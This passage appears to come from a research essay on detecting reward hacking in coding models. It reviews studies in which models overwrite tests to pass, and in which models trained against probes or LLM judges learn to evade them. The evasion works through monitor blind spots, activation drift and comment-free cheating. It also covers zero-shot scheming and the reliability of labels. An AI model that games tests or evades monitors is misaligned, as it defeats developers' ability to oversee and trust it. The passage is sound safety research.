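$X$ is the pair of answers compared, $S$ is the internal representation, and $Y$ is the human preference between the answers. $I$ measures how much information one variable carries about another, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training discards information that doesn't help predict $Y$. In a standard reward model, the outliers were more scattered and didn't reliably correspond to reward hacking.

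One possible reason is the number of dimensions. To reach the 1% threshold, an otherwise typical answer must move about 6 standard deviations in a single direction when there are 100 dimensions, but nearly 15 when there are 4,096, because more ordinary variation in the other directions hides the change. A compressed representation can make the same change easier to detect if it preserves that change. It might not preserve information about tampering, since people comparing two answers may not know that either involves tampering.

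The false-positive rate is uncertain as well, because the 1% is a target that depends on the bell-curve assumption. Miao and colleagues discarded outlying trusted answers before fitting the curve, so the detector may flag more than 1% of all trusted answers. GPT-4 also looked for visible faults such as repetition and excessive caution, which may be easier to detect than a forged test result in otherwise normal code.

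Wong and colleagues' public code would allow a cleaner test. One could fit the Mahalanobis distance, or Keenan and colleagues' weight-perturbation method, on correct solutions to easy problems, then check how well it distinguishes solutions that overwrite the tests from correct solutions to hard problems. One could do this for a copy of Qwen3-4B that learned to cheat and for a second copy fine-tuned directly on the first copy's cheating solutions. The two would behave much the same, but the second copy's cheating would be planted. If detectors did much better on the second copy, planting would have made detection easier. Wong and colleagues don't report this comparison.

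### Training against a detector

An obvious use for a detector is to penalise whatever it flags. Jenner and colleagues list as an open question whether this would teach a model not to tamper or merely to evade the detector.

Training on answers that pass a detector could easily favor cheating that evades it. Suppose a detector catches 99% of one kind of cheating answer and none of another, and 99 out of 100 cheating answers are of the first kind. It catches 98% of cheating overall. If developers discard the flagged answers and train on the rest, about half of the remaining cheating is of the kind the detector misses. A nearly perfect score before training is therefore weak evidence of how well the detector will do afterwards.

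Wong and colleagues observed something like this with two kinds of monitor, a probe they trained on labelled examples from other tasks and a larger language model that read the solutions. They set both to flag about 5% of honest solutions in validation data. Most training runs ended in cheating even though they subtracted points for every flag.

They compared the real monitors with artificial ones that were given the right answer but made mistakes at random, which left no pattern for the model to exploit. Even an artificial monitor with 70% accuracy did as well as or better than the real ones, although the real ones had been at least that accurate before training.

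With a penalty of 3 points and an artificial monitor that is right 90% of the time, the expected rewards are roughly

$$\text{cheating: } 3.5-0.9\times3=0.8,\qquad \text{honest: } 0.5+0.35\times3-0.1\times3=1.25,$$

because the model solved about 35% of problems honestly when cheating usually began. If the false-positive rate stays the same, cheating pays again once the monitor catches fewer than 75% of cases. A model therefore needs only a moderate weakness in the monitor.

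The model evaded the probe in two stages. It first moved towards cheating solutions that the probe would have missed from the start. Later, when cheating was already common, its activations also changed. Wong and colleagues measured this change by running the same solutions through the original and trained models. On a scale from 0 to 1, the probe scored the trained model's activations 0.24 lower on average. Someone who examined only the finished model would miss the order of these stages.

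A probe trained on examples of the model's own test-overwriting prevented cheating much better. When Wong and colleagues repeated the three training runs that had supplied those examples, no run ended in cheating and the activations didn't drift. In seven new runs with the same problems in a different order, the probe still suppressed cheating, but its scores drifted down by 0.32. Even a small change in training can therefore affect a probe's scores.

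Discarding flagged solutions rather than penalising them prevented drift for the probes, but the models still found cheating solutions that the probes missed. This fits the calculation above, because discarding gives no reward for changing how the network represents a flagged solution. It does still favour solutions the detector misses.

Jiang and colleagues got better results. They gave a reward of 1 for passing the visible tests and subtracted up to $\lambda$ points, depending on the score from their activation-based detector. Without a penalty, 82–91% of the solutions that passed were cheating. With a $\lambda$ of 2 or 10, this fell to 1–5%, and the detector remained accurate as the model changed. With a $\lambda$ of 0.5, 81% of passes were cheating. At that setting, a cheating solution that the detector recognised with full confidence still earned 0.5, more than the 0 points for an honest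 failure.

Part of the difference is probably that Jiang and colleagues trained their detector on labelled cheating from the same kind of task, as Wong and colleagues did with their more successful probe. But such examples aren't enough by themselves. A penalty based on the words in the files also used them, and its AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.14 after 240 steps as the model learned to cheat with almost no comments in its code. The activation-based detector, which played no part in that training run, still flagged 96% of the cheating.

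This last result suggests keeping a second, different kind of detector out of training, but it should not share the first detector's weaknesses. In Wong and colleagues' experiments, training against one language-model judge reduced its accuracy by 43% and that of three other judges by 30–34%.

Ordinary backdoor benchmarks don't measure this problem, because the researcher plants the backdoor without considering the detector. Exceptions include Keenan and colleagues' test against Mahalanobis detectors and earlier work they cite, in which attackers disguised activations to get past detectors. But those attackers evade the detector deliberately, whereas a developer trying to stop learned tampering can accidentally train a model to evade it. If developers use a detector only to check finished models, there is less pressure towards evasion, although retraining until a model passes would bring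 some of it back.

### Tampering that training never rewarded

A model might also tamper without ever having done so in training. Jenner and colleagues point out that backdoor training explicitly teaches the bad behaviour, whereas a scheming model, one that behaves well in training to gain an opportunity later, might misbehave "zero-shot", without earlier practice. Similarly, a coding agent could learn to seek passing tests in an environment where it can't edit them, then rewrite the tests when it first gets access.

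The line between this and learned tampering isn't sharp. Wong and colleagues cite evidence that models which learn simple reward hacks can go on to more complex ones. A model might therefore earn reward with a crude trick in training and use a much better one later.

If training never rewarded the behaviour, nothing in training would have favoured a separate mechanism for it. Insertion artefacts would be absent, and a detector would have to recognise existing abilities being used in a new way. Labelled examples from training wouldn't help much, since none would show the behaviour. A detector that needs only trusted data, if it works, has its greatest advantage in this case.

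Jenner and colleagues suggest that adversarial images or broken spurious correlations might be better stand-ins for learned tampering than backdoors. A classifier misreads an adversarial image because of what it learned for other reasons, not because anyone trained it to. The results so far are mixed. Weight perturbation detected most adversarial images, but EleutherAI's Mahalanobis detector did no better than chance on a classifier built to resist them. The results from ACE, a method for handling spurious correlations, are more encouraging, since it did well on both the vault and the stories.

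### How much certain labels are worth

The main argument for still using planted behaviours is that the researcher knows where they are. Keenan and colleagues had no reliable source of naturally deceptive models, and backdoors with known locations gave them a reproducible test. Without reliable labels, it may be impossible to tell whether a detector has missed an anomaly or correctly passed a normal input.

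But researchers can now get nearly certain labels without planting the behaviour. Wong and colleagues studied a model that had learned from reward to cheat, and they could run every solution against the original tests, outside the model's reach. If a solution passed the model's own version of the tests but failed the originals, the model had cheated. The researchers acknowledge that such clear loopholes and labels make the setting simpler than most real uses.

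Imperfect labels are also less of a problem for some questions than for others. Suppose that a share $a$ of the cases labelled anomalous are really normal, a share $b$ of those labelled normal are really anomalous, and the mistakes are random. If a detector's true AUROC is $A$, the measured value is

$$A_{\text{measured}} = 0.5+(1-a-b)(A-0.5).$$

With 4% of each group mislabeled, a perfect detector would appear to score 0.96, and one at chance would still score 0.5. Such labels are good enough to show whether a detector works at all on learned tampering, but less suitable for choosing between two detectors that both score above 0.95.

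However, the labeling mistakes may not be random. A second AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed with 95.9% of the first judge's labels on an earlier part of Jiang and colleagues' data. If even half of the disagreements were random mistakes by the first judge, a measured AUROC of 0.997 would be surprisingly high. Either the labels are better than the disagreement suggests, or the detector has learned some of the first judge's mistakes. It could have learned them because some of its features come from files that the judge could also see.

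Planted labels can be certain and still mark the wrong thing. A researcher can know that a prompt contains Bob's name without knowing whether the model used Bob's faulty rule or processed the question normally. The choice of what to label also matters in test-gaming. When the model could edit its tests, Jiang and colleagues' detectors trained on labels that marked attempts to cheat scored at least 0.95 at recognising those attempts. When the labels marked only successful cheating, the scores fell to between 0.13 and 0.65, because many failed attempts were labelled normal and most of the detectors learned to rank attempts below honest work.

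Being certain of the labels is therefore a fairly weak reason to study planted backdoors instead of learned test-gaming. It is a stronger reason when nobody can check the outcome independently, as with a forged bank record that passes every available inspection, or when the behaviour has never occurred. Planted cases can then at least reveal which detectors fail on a known anomaly. But the researcher who plants a behaviour chooses its form, and a model that learns to tamper on its own may do it differently.
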